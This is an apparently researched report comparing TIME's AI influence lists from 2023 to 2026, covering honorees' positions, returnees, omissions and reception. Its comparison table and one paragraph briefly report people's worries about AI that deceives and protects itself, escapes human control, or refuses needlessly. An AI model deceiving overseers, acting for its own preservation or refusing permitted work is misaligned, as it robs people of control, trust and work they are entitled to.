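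Jang's influence also depended on her position. Soon after TIME published the list, she moved to lead OpenAI Labs, which researches new ways for people to use AI. OpenAI still controlled ChatGPT's rules and assigned the work of setting them to others.

### David Sacks

Sacks wants the government to leave AI companies alone as far as possible. He argues that the United States can't otherwise beat China to superintelligence, according to *What does Trump's AI czar want?*. In 2025 he was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He could do both because he was a special government employee, a temporary status that limits a person to 130 days' work a year.

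David Sacks's power came from his access to Trump. Andrew R. Chow and Harry Booth, in TIME's *David Sacks* (2026), called him instrumental in a December 2025 executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this victory was limited. Sacks left the czar role in March 2026, when he reached the time limit, and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers.

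Chow and Booth wrote that after leaving office, Sacks reportedly advised Trump to postpone an order on government testing of AI models. Less than two weeks later, Trump signed a revised version that shortened the government's early access to new models. If the report is right, this is unusually good evidence that Sacks still had influence, because the text changed after he intervened. It also shows that his influence was limited, since Trump did sign an order for testing.

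In July 2026 Sacks pointed to the strong performance of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and argued that restricting American developers could help China overtake them. Kimi K3 is good evidence that Chinese companies are serious competitors, but not that regulation would help them, because China was catching up even though Congress had passed no law regulating the most advanced models. Sacks needs to show that particular rules, such as testing before release, would slow American companies enough to matter.

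### Henna Virkkunen

Virkkunen, a Finnish politician, is the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. Unlike Russell and Bengio, she has a law to enforce, the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks to society. From August 2026 the Commission can fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission also lists among her duties the "rapid and effective" enforcement of two other laws, one on online services and one on dominant digital platforms.

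TIME praised Virkkunen mostly for making things easier for companies. Desmarais reported that the magazine began its profile by saying Europe had "lagged behind the US and China in AI development" while leading on regulation. It then credited her with planning large-scale computing infrastructure and simpler rules, and with getting AI companies to sign a code of practice that helps them comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

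Virkkunen's later actions complicate her reputation as an enforcer. In September 2025 she opposed delaying the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). She had earlier warned that a delay could undermine legal certainty. On 12 November she announced "targeted amendments" to the Act, and a Euronews headline gave legal certainty as the reason (*EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*, 2025). A week later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

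This was a partial retreat. In September Virkkunen had also stressed that technical standards must be ready, and companies cannot easily follow rules that depend on unfinished standards. But American technology companies and the Trump administration had been attacking the Act for slowing innovation, and they got part of what they wanted.

### Pope Leo XIV

Pope Leo XIV is mainly concerned about AI's effect on workers. He chose his name partly because of AI, as a tribute to Leo XIII, who led the Church during the Industrial Revolution. According to America (2025), TIME wrote that Leo XIII "railed against" economic systems that turned workers into commodities. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

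TIME's admiring profile called Pope Leo a "formidable" and unexpected "spiritual counterweight" to Silicon Valley, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo listed in Time magazine’s ‘100 most influential people in AI’*. Chow, who wrote it, added that Leo was "already making good on his vow" to address AI, Angelus News (2025) reported. Leo had spoken about AI, but he had been pope for less than four months, and it was too early to see an effect on any company or law.

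Catholic outlets covered the pope's selection widely and quoted TIME at length. The number of articles overstates the amount of independent reporting, because Angelus News ran the same story as Catholic News Agency, and America ran one from the news service OSV. The coverage is evidence of how widely TIME's praise spread among Catholics, not a separate assessment of the pope's influence.

Pope Leo XIV can influence AI by persuading some of the world's 1.4 billion Catholics, who include voters, trade unionists, legislators and engineers, though he cannot fine a company or rewrite a chatbot's rules. Leo XIII's 1891 letter on labour, *Rerum Novarum*, encouraged Catholic unions and political parties over several decades. If Leo XIV has a similarly gradual effect, a yearly list will measure it poorly. TIME evidently still considered him influential, and put him on its general list for 2026 with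 a tribute by the film director Martin Scorsese, according to Christian Today's *Pope Leo XIV listed among Time’s 2026 100 most influential people* (2026).

### Where they disagree

| Honoree | Main worry | Remedy | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | People lose control of AGI | Companies prove safety first | Scientific reputation |
| Bengio | AI that deceives and protects itself | AI without goals, and stronger oversight | Research |
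| Jang | Needless refusals as well as real harm | More precise product rules | Her job at OpenAI |
| Sacks | China overtakes the United States | Few restrictions on companies | Access to the president |
| Virkkunen | Europe falls behind, or its law is unclear | Binding but simpler rules | European law |
| Pope Leo XIV | AI degrades work and human dignity | Moral limits on its use | Authority among Catholics |

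Russell and Sacks both think the stakes are enormous, but they disagree about which mistake would be worse. Sacks thinks it would be losing the race to China. Russell thinks winning the race with a system nobody can control would be no victory, and he has compared people facing AGI to chimpanzees facing humans. Their dispute depends on how likely the most advanced systems are to escape control and how much delay safety rules would cause. An agreement with China would weaken Sacks's argument considerably, because American companies could then slow down without falling behind.

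Much of the AI Act concerns ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and its rules bind companies only when they do business in Europe. It was not designed to settle the argument between the opposing sides, although Virkkunen's position looks like a compromise.

The pope is concerned that millions of people could lose their jobs or bargaining power, which could happen even if AI stayed under human control and America stayed ahead of China. The data workers Miceli studies are already badly paid in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Korinek, the economist among the Thinkers, warns that in the worst case AI could cause mass impoverishment, which he considers both a moral and an economic failure. He also argues that the United States needs broad public support to keep its technological lead, and so must look after the people who lose out. That argument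 gives Sacks, who wants America to stay ahead, a reason to share the pope's concern.

### Whether TIME tested their views

TIME mostly reported what these people think and why they matter, without asking whether they are right. Its three-paragraph 2026 profile of Sacks, for example, quotes no critic. Chow and Booth mentioned that he stayed at Craft Ventures while in government, but did not ask whether the firm stood to gain from the policies he promoted.

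TIME's reporters included more scrutiny in other short profiles. Miceli's includes her own doubt about whether her research had helped anyone, which is the right question to ask about influence. Perrigo's profile of Altman included warnings from security experts. Sacks's profile would have benefited from similar scrutiny, since his claim about China is at least partly about facts, but it gives only his conclusion and the name of one Chinese model.

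## How the 2025 list differs from those of 2023, 2024 and 2026

TIME has published four editions of the list. All of them use the same four groups, but the groups have changed in size.

| Edition | Published | Leaders | Innovators | Shapers | Thinkers | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 September | 24 | 23 | 26 | 24 | 97 |
| 2024 | 5 September | 15 | 25 | 36 | 23 | 99 |
| 2025 | 28 August | 23 | 24 | 28 | 25 | 100 |
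| 2026 | 27 August | 23 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 95 |

The 2025 list is the only one of the four that names more than 100 people. In 2023, 2024 and 2026 TIME named exactly 100, and because some people shared an entry, those lists had fewer than 100 entries.

**2023.** The Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune reported that the first list had 43 corporate leaders and founders, and 41 women and nonbinary people, with some people possibly counted in both groups. Nine of the 23 Innovators in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) were writers, musicians, artists or film-makers, including the singer Grimes. The Thinkers included some of the industry's best-known critics, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. Jacobs called the full list "a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI.

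The 2024 list had ten more Shapers and nine fewer Leaders than the 2023 list. The newsletter *What's brewing in AI* connected this shift with the debate over regulation. Part of the shift came from how TIME sorted people, since it counted two chief executives, Amodei and Huffman, as Shapers that year. Jacobs wrote in the letter published by TIME (2024) that start-up laboratories had dominated 2023, but a few technology giants now had outsize influence. The heads of three of those giants, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, joined the list.

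TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) has more joint entries. Altman shares one with Brockman and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, and Dario Amodei shares one with his sister Daniela. The Leaders include A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, and Arvind Raman, acting head of the American government's centre for testing AI. The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), a Reuters story, places the list amid debate over AI's impact.

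### Who came back in 2025

The earlier lists make it possible to identify 13 of the 16 returning honorees whom Jacobs mentioned in the 2025 editor's letter.

| Earlier appearances | Named again in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Jensen Huang |
| 2023 only | Elon Musk, Alexandr Wang, Stuart Russell, Fei-Fei Li |
| 2024 only | Mark Zuckerberg, Nat Friedman, C.C. Wei, Steve Huffman, Masayoshi Son |

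The other three must be Shapers or Thinkers. There are four of them if TIME counted Wang and Friedman's joint entry once.

Ten of the 13 are Leaders, a group of 24 people, while none of the 24 Innovators had been on an earlier list. The overall figure of 16 does not show this difference. TIME keeps a fairly stable set of powerful executives and looks for new founders, artists and scientists each year.

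TIME brought back about the same share of previously named people in 2025 as in 2024. The number who returned rose from nine to 16, but by 2025 there were also many more people who could return. The nine who returned in 2024 were 9% of the first list, and the 16 who returned in 2025 were about 8% of the 191 different people named on the first two lists.

At least 87 of the 100 people on the 2024 list were not on the 2025 list. Of the 15 Leaders in 2024, only Altman, Huang, Zuckerberg, Wei and Son were Leaders again in 2025. Pichai, Nadella and Hassabis lost their places in that group, as did Zhuang Rongwen, the head of China's internet regulator.

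Losing a place on the list is weak evidence of losing influence, because people often come back after a year or more. Musk, Wang, Russell and Li were all on the 2023 list, missed 2024 and returned in 2025. Brockman, Daniela Amodei and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind also missed 2024, and were back in 2026. The editors more likely left Musk out in 2024 because they wanted variety, or thought they had nothing new to write about him, than because he had stopped being influential in AI for a year.

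TIME also tends to replace people with their colleagues. In 2024 it chose Piotr Dabkowski, a co-founder of the voice company ElevenLabs, and in 2025 it chose the other co-founder, Mati Staniszewski. Three larger organisations had a different person on each of the first three lists.

| Organisation | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Margrethe Vestager | Thierry Breton | Henna Virkkunen |
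| Britain's AI safety body | Ian Hogarth | Matt Clifford, Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung | Oliver Ilott |
| Salesforce | Clara Shih | Silvio Savarese | Adam Evans |

Some of these changes followed changes of job, as when Virkkunen took over technology policy from Breton and Vestager. The Salesforce row deserves more attention because the company's chief executive owns TIME. One Salesforce executive on a list of 100 could easily be a coincidence, but having one on three lists in a row makes it more likely that the editors see the company as a regular part of the field. Its size in business software could explain that.

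### Safety researchers and officials

According to the 2024 letter, concerns about safety "animate many" of that year's honorees. Counting two types of people by the same rule in each year is one way to check whether this was new.

In this count, a safety researcher is someone whose main work was research on how to control advanced AI or on how dangerous it could become. This definition excludes chief executives, campaigners and people who study present harms such as bias. An official is someone with a post in a national or state government, a legislature, a public agency or the European Commission. People who fit both definitions count in both groups.

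| | 2023 | 2024 | Confirmed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 6: Bengio, Paul Christiano, Dan Hendrycks, Jan Leike, Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 7: Beth Barnes, Bengio, Katja Grace, Irving, Daniel Kokotajlo, Leike, Chris Olah | Bengio, Russell |
| Officials | 7, including Vestager and Hogarth | 16, including Breton and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo | Sacks, Virkkunen, Chappaz, Ilott |

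The number of safety researchers rose only from six in 2023 to seven in 2024, or from nine to ten if debatable cases are included. Those cases are Max Tegmark, Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever in 2023, and Sutskever, Leung and Amanda Askell of Anthropic in 2024.

The number of officials more than doubled, to 16. Four of them worked for or advised the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which did not exist under that name when the first list came out. The officials also include Lina Khan, the head of the American competition regulator, and the California state senator Scott Wiener. Counting the United Nations technology envoy and the governor of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund would bring the total to 18.

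Most of the safety researchers on the 2024 list were specialists few readers would have known. Barnes founded METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Olah researches how neural networks work internally. Grace studies what AI experts expect to happen. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and criticised it publicly.

Nobody confirmed to be on the 2025 list closely matches Barnes or Olah. Russell and Bengio work on the same problems, but they are celebrated professors whom TIME had already listed. Ilott's job was to run such work, as leader of the institute where Irving directed research. Jang's team wrote rules for a product.

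That is not enough to conclude that TIME lost interest in safety research. Every safety researcher in the table for 2023 and 2024 was a Shaper or a Thinker, and the 2025 names confirmed for those two groups are only a partial roll, so the table gives no total for that year. The same caution applies to officials. (Pope Leo XIV is technically a head of state, but TIME did not choose him for governing the Vatican.)

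### Who survived into 2026

Three of the 2025 Leaders were Leaders again in 2026: Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei. None of the 2025 Innovators was a Leader or an Innovator in 2026. Li also returned that year and appeared on the cover.

The 2026 list left out several people named in 2025. They included Zuckerberg, Huang, Son and the robot maker Wang Xingxing, according to Вильтовский's *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (2026), and Liang Wenfeng, Ren Zhengfei and C.C. Wei, according to 凤凰网's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026).

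At least nine of the 2026 Leaders and Innovators supply chips, memory or data centres, compared with eight in 2025. The 2026 group includes Hock Tan of the chipmaker Broadcom, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. The names therefore do not support Вильтовский's conclusion that TIME's attention had moved from suppliers of computing power to developers of applications.

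In several cases TIME seems to have covered the same subject through a different person. Huawei's place went from Ren to He Tingbo, a director of the company. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3, replaced Liang; both founded Chinese laboratories whose models worry American competitors. Among robot makers, Deng Taihua of AgiBot replaced Wang Xingxing. A magazine that wants fresh profiles would understandably make such substitutions, so Liang's absence is poor evidence that DeepSeek had stopped mattering.

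In the Chinese article that 凤凰网 carried, the technology outlet Zhidongxi counted 11 honorees of Chinese descent in 2026, down from 13 in 2025. It counted *huaren*, ethnic Chinese people of any nationality, so the 2026 count includes Li, an American who runs a company in the United States. The 2025 count would have included Huang, also an American, and Wei, whose company is Taiwanese.

The number of ethnic Chinese honorees is a misleading measure of China's position in AI, because it fell in 2026 while the number of honorees from mainland Chinese companies rose. Four people from those companies were Leaders or Innovators in 2025: Liang, Ren, Wang Xingxing and James Peng of the driverless-car company Pony.ai. In 2026 there were eight, from ByteDance, Huawei, Alibaba, SMIC, BYD, Moonshot, AgiBot and Zhipu. The eight do not include Xiao Hong, whose start-up, Manus, was bought by Meta in late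 2025.

### Arguments about omissions

Each edition has left out prominent people. The 2023 list omitted Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg but included Rootport, a Japanese manga author little known to most American readers. All three executives were on the 2024 list.

The obvious omission from the 2024 list was Musk, and the New York Post published an article about it. TIME had included two film actors, Scarlett Johansson and Anil Kapoor. Both had a claim to be there, because Johansson had objected publicly to a ChatGPT voice that sounded like hers and Kapoor had won a court order in India against unauthorised AI imitations of him. But both had far less money and computing power than Musk, so a reader who took "most influential" literally had reason to complain that he was left out.

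Huang's absence provoked a similar reaction in 2026. In its headline, Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) called it inexplicable that Huang and Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, were missing when Paris Hilton and the actor Ben Affleck were on the list. The complaint is stronger for Huang, who had been on all three previous lists and whose company still supplied chips to much of the industry. Su was on the 2024 list but was not among the Leaders or Innovators in 2025.

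TIME has partly explained its choices. According to 凤凰网, the magazine said that it chose the 100 people who best represented the year's important trends. Its examples were the stock-market listing of Musk's AI business, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the use of AI in war, and the rise of Moonshot's models. On that basis, a newcomer can displace someone more powerful whose position has not changed, and Nvidia's dominance was no longer new by August 2026.

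Listing the year's main characters is a reasonable way to edit a magazine, but it does not fit a title about the most influential people. The two lists would overlap, but Huang would be on a list of the most influential people even in a quiet year. TIME could avoid most of the complaints by telling readers which list it is publishing.

By contrast, eight months earlier, on 11 December 2025, TIME had named "The Architects of AI" its Person of the Year and shown Huang on one of the two covers with seven others, including Su and Zuckerberg. The Tom's Hardware headline used "Architects of AI" for the 2026 list, but the two selections are separate. Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025) reported that TIME saw the presence of AI executives at Trump's inauguration as a sign of the industry's new prominence. It also quoted Thomas Husson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who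 thought 2025 was the year AI became part of mainstream life.

Being named TIME's Person of the Year, like being included on one of its lists, does not imply approval. DW (2025) noted that earlier choices included Hitler and Stalin, and that TIME had also described AI's environmental harm. The 2025 title went to people who build AI, whereas the August TIME100 AI list also included a pope, a bereaved mother and several regulators.

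### The reception of the 2025 list

Sustained criticism of the 2025 list is hard to find. Much of the coverage came from honorees' employers, who had no reason to question the selection. The University of Virginia, MIT and Climate Change AI announced their own people. Harvard's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine’s list of 100 Most Influential People* (2025) said that her appearance alongside Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg underscored the global impact of her work. This gives the list too much credit, because being named alongside Altman is not evidence of anything Sweeney, a data privacy specialist, has done.

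News organisations often highlighted honorees with ties to their readers' region. GeekWire's *Time’s 100 most influential people in AI includes tech leaders* (2025) highlighted people with roots in Seattle and the Pacific Northwest, beginning with Amazon's Andy Jassy. Desmarais did the same for Europeans, and also called Lyonne and Garcia "not-so-obvious additions" without objecting to either.

One possible reason the 2025 list drew little criticism is that it had most of the names a casual reader would look for. Altman, Musk, Huang and Zuckerberg were all Leaders, and 2025 is the only year in which all four were on the list. Pichai and Nadella were not among the Leaders, so critics could still have made the same argument about them that Tom's Hardware later made about Huang.
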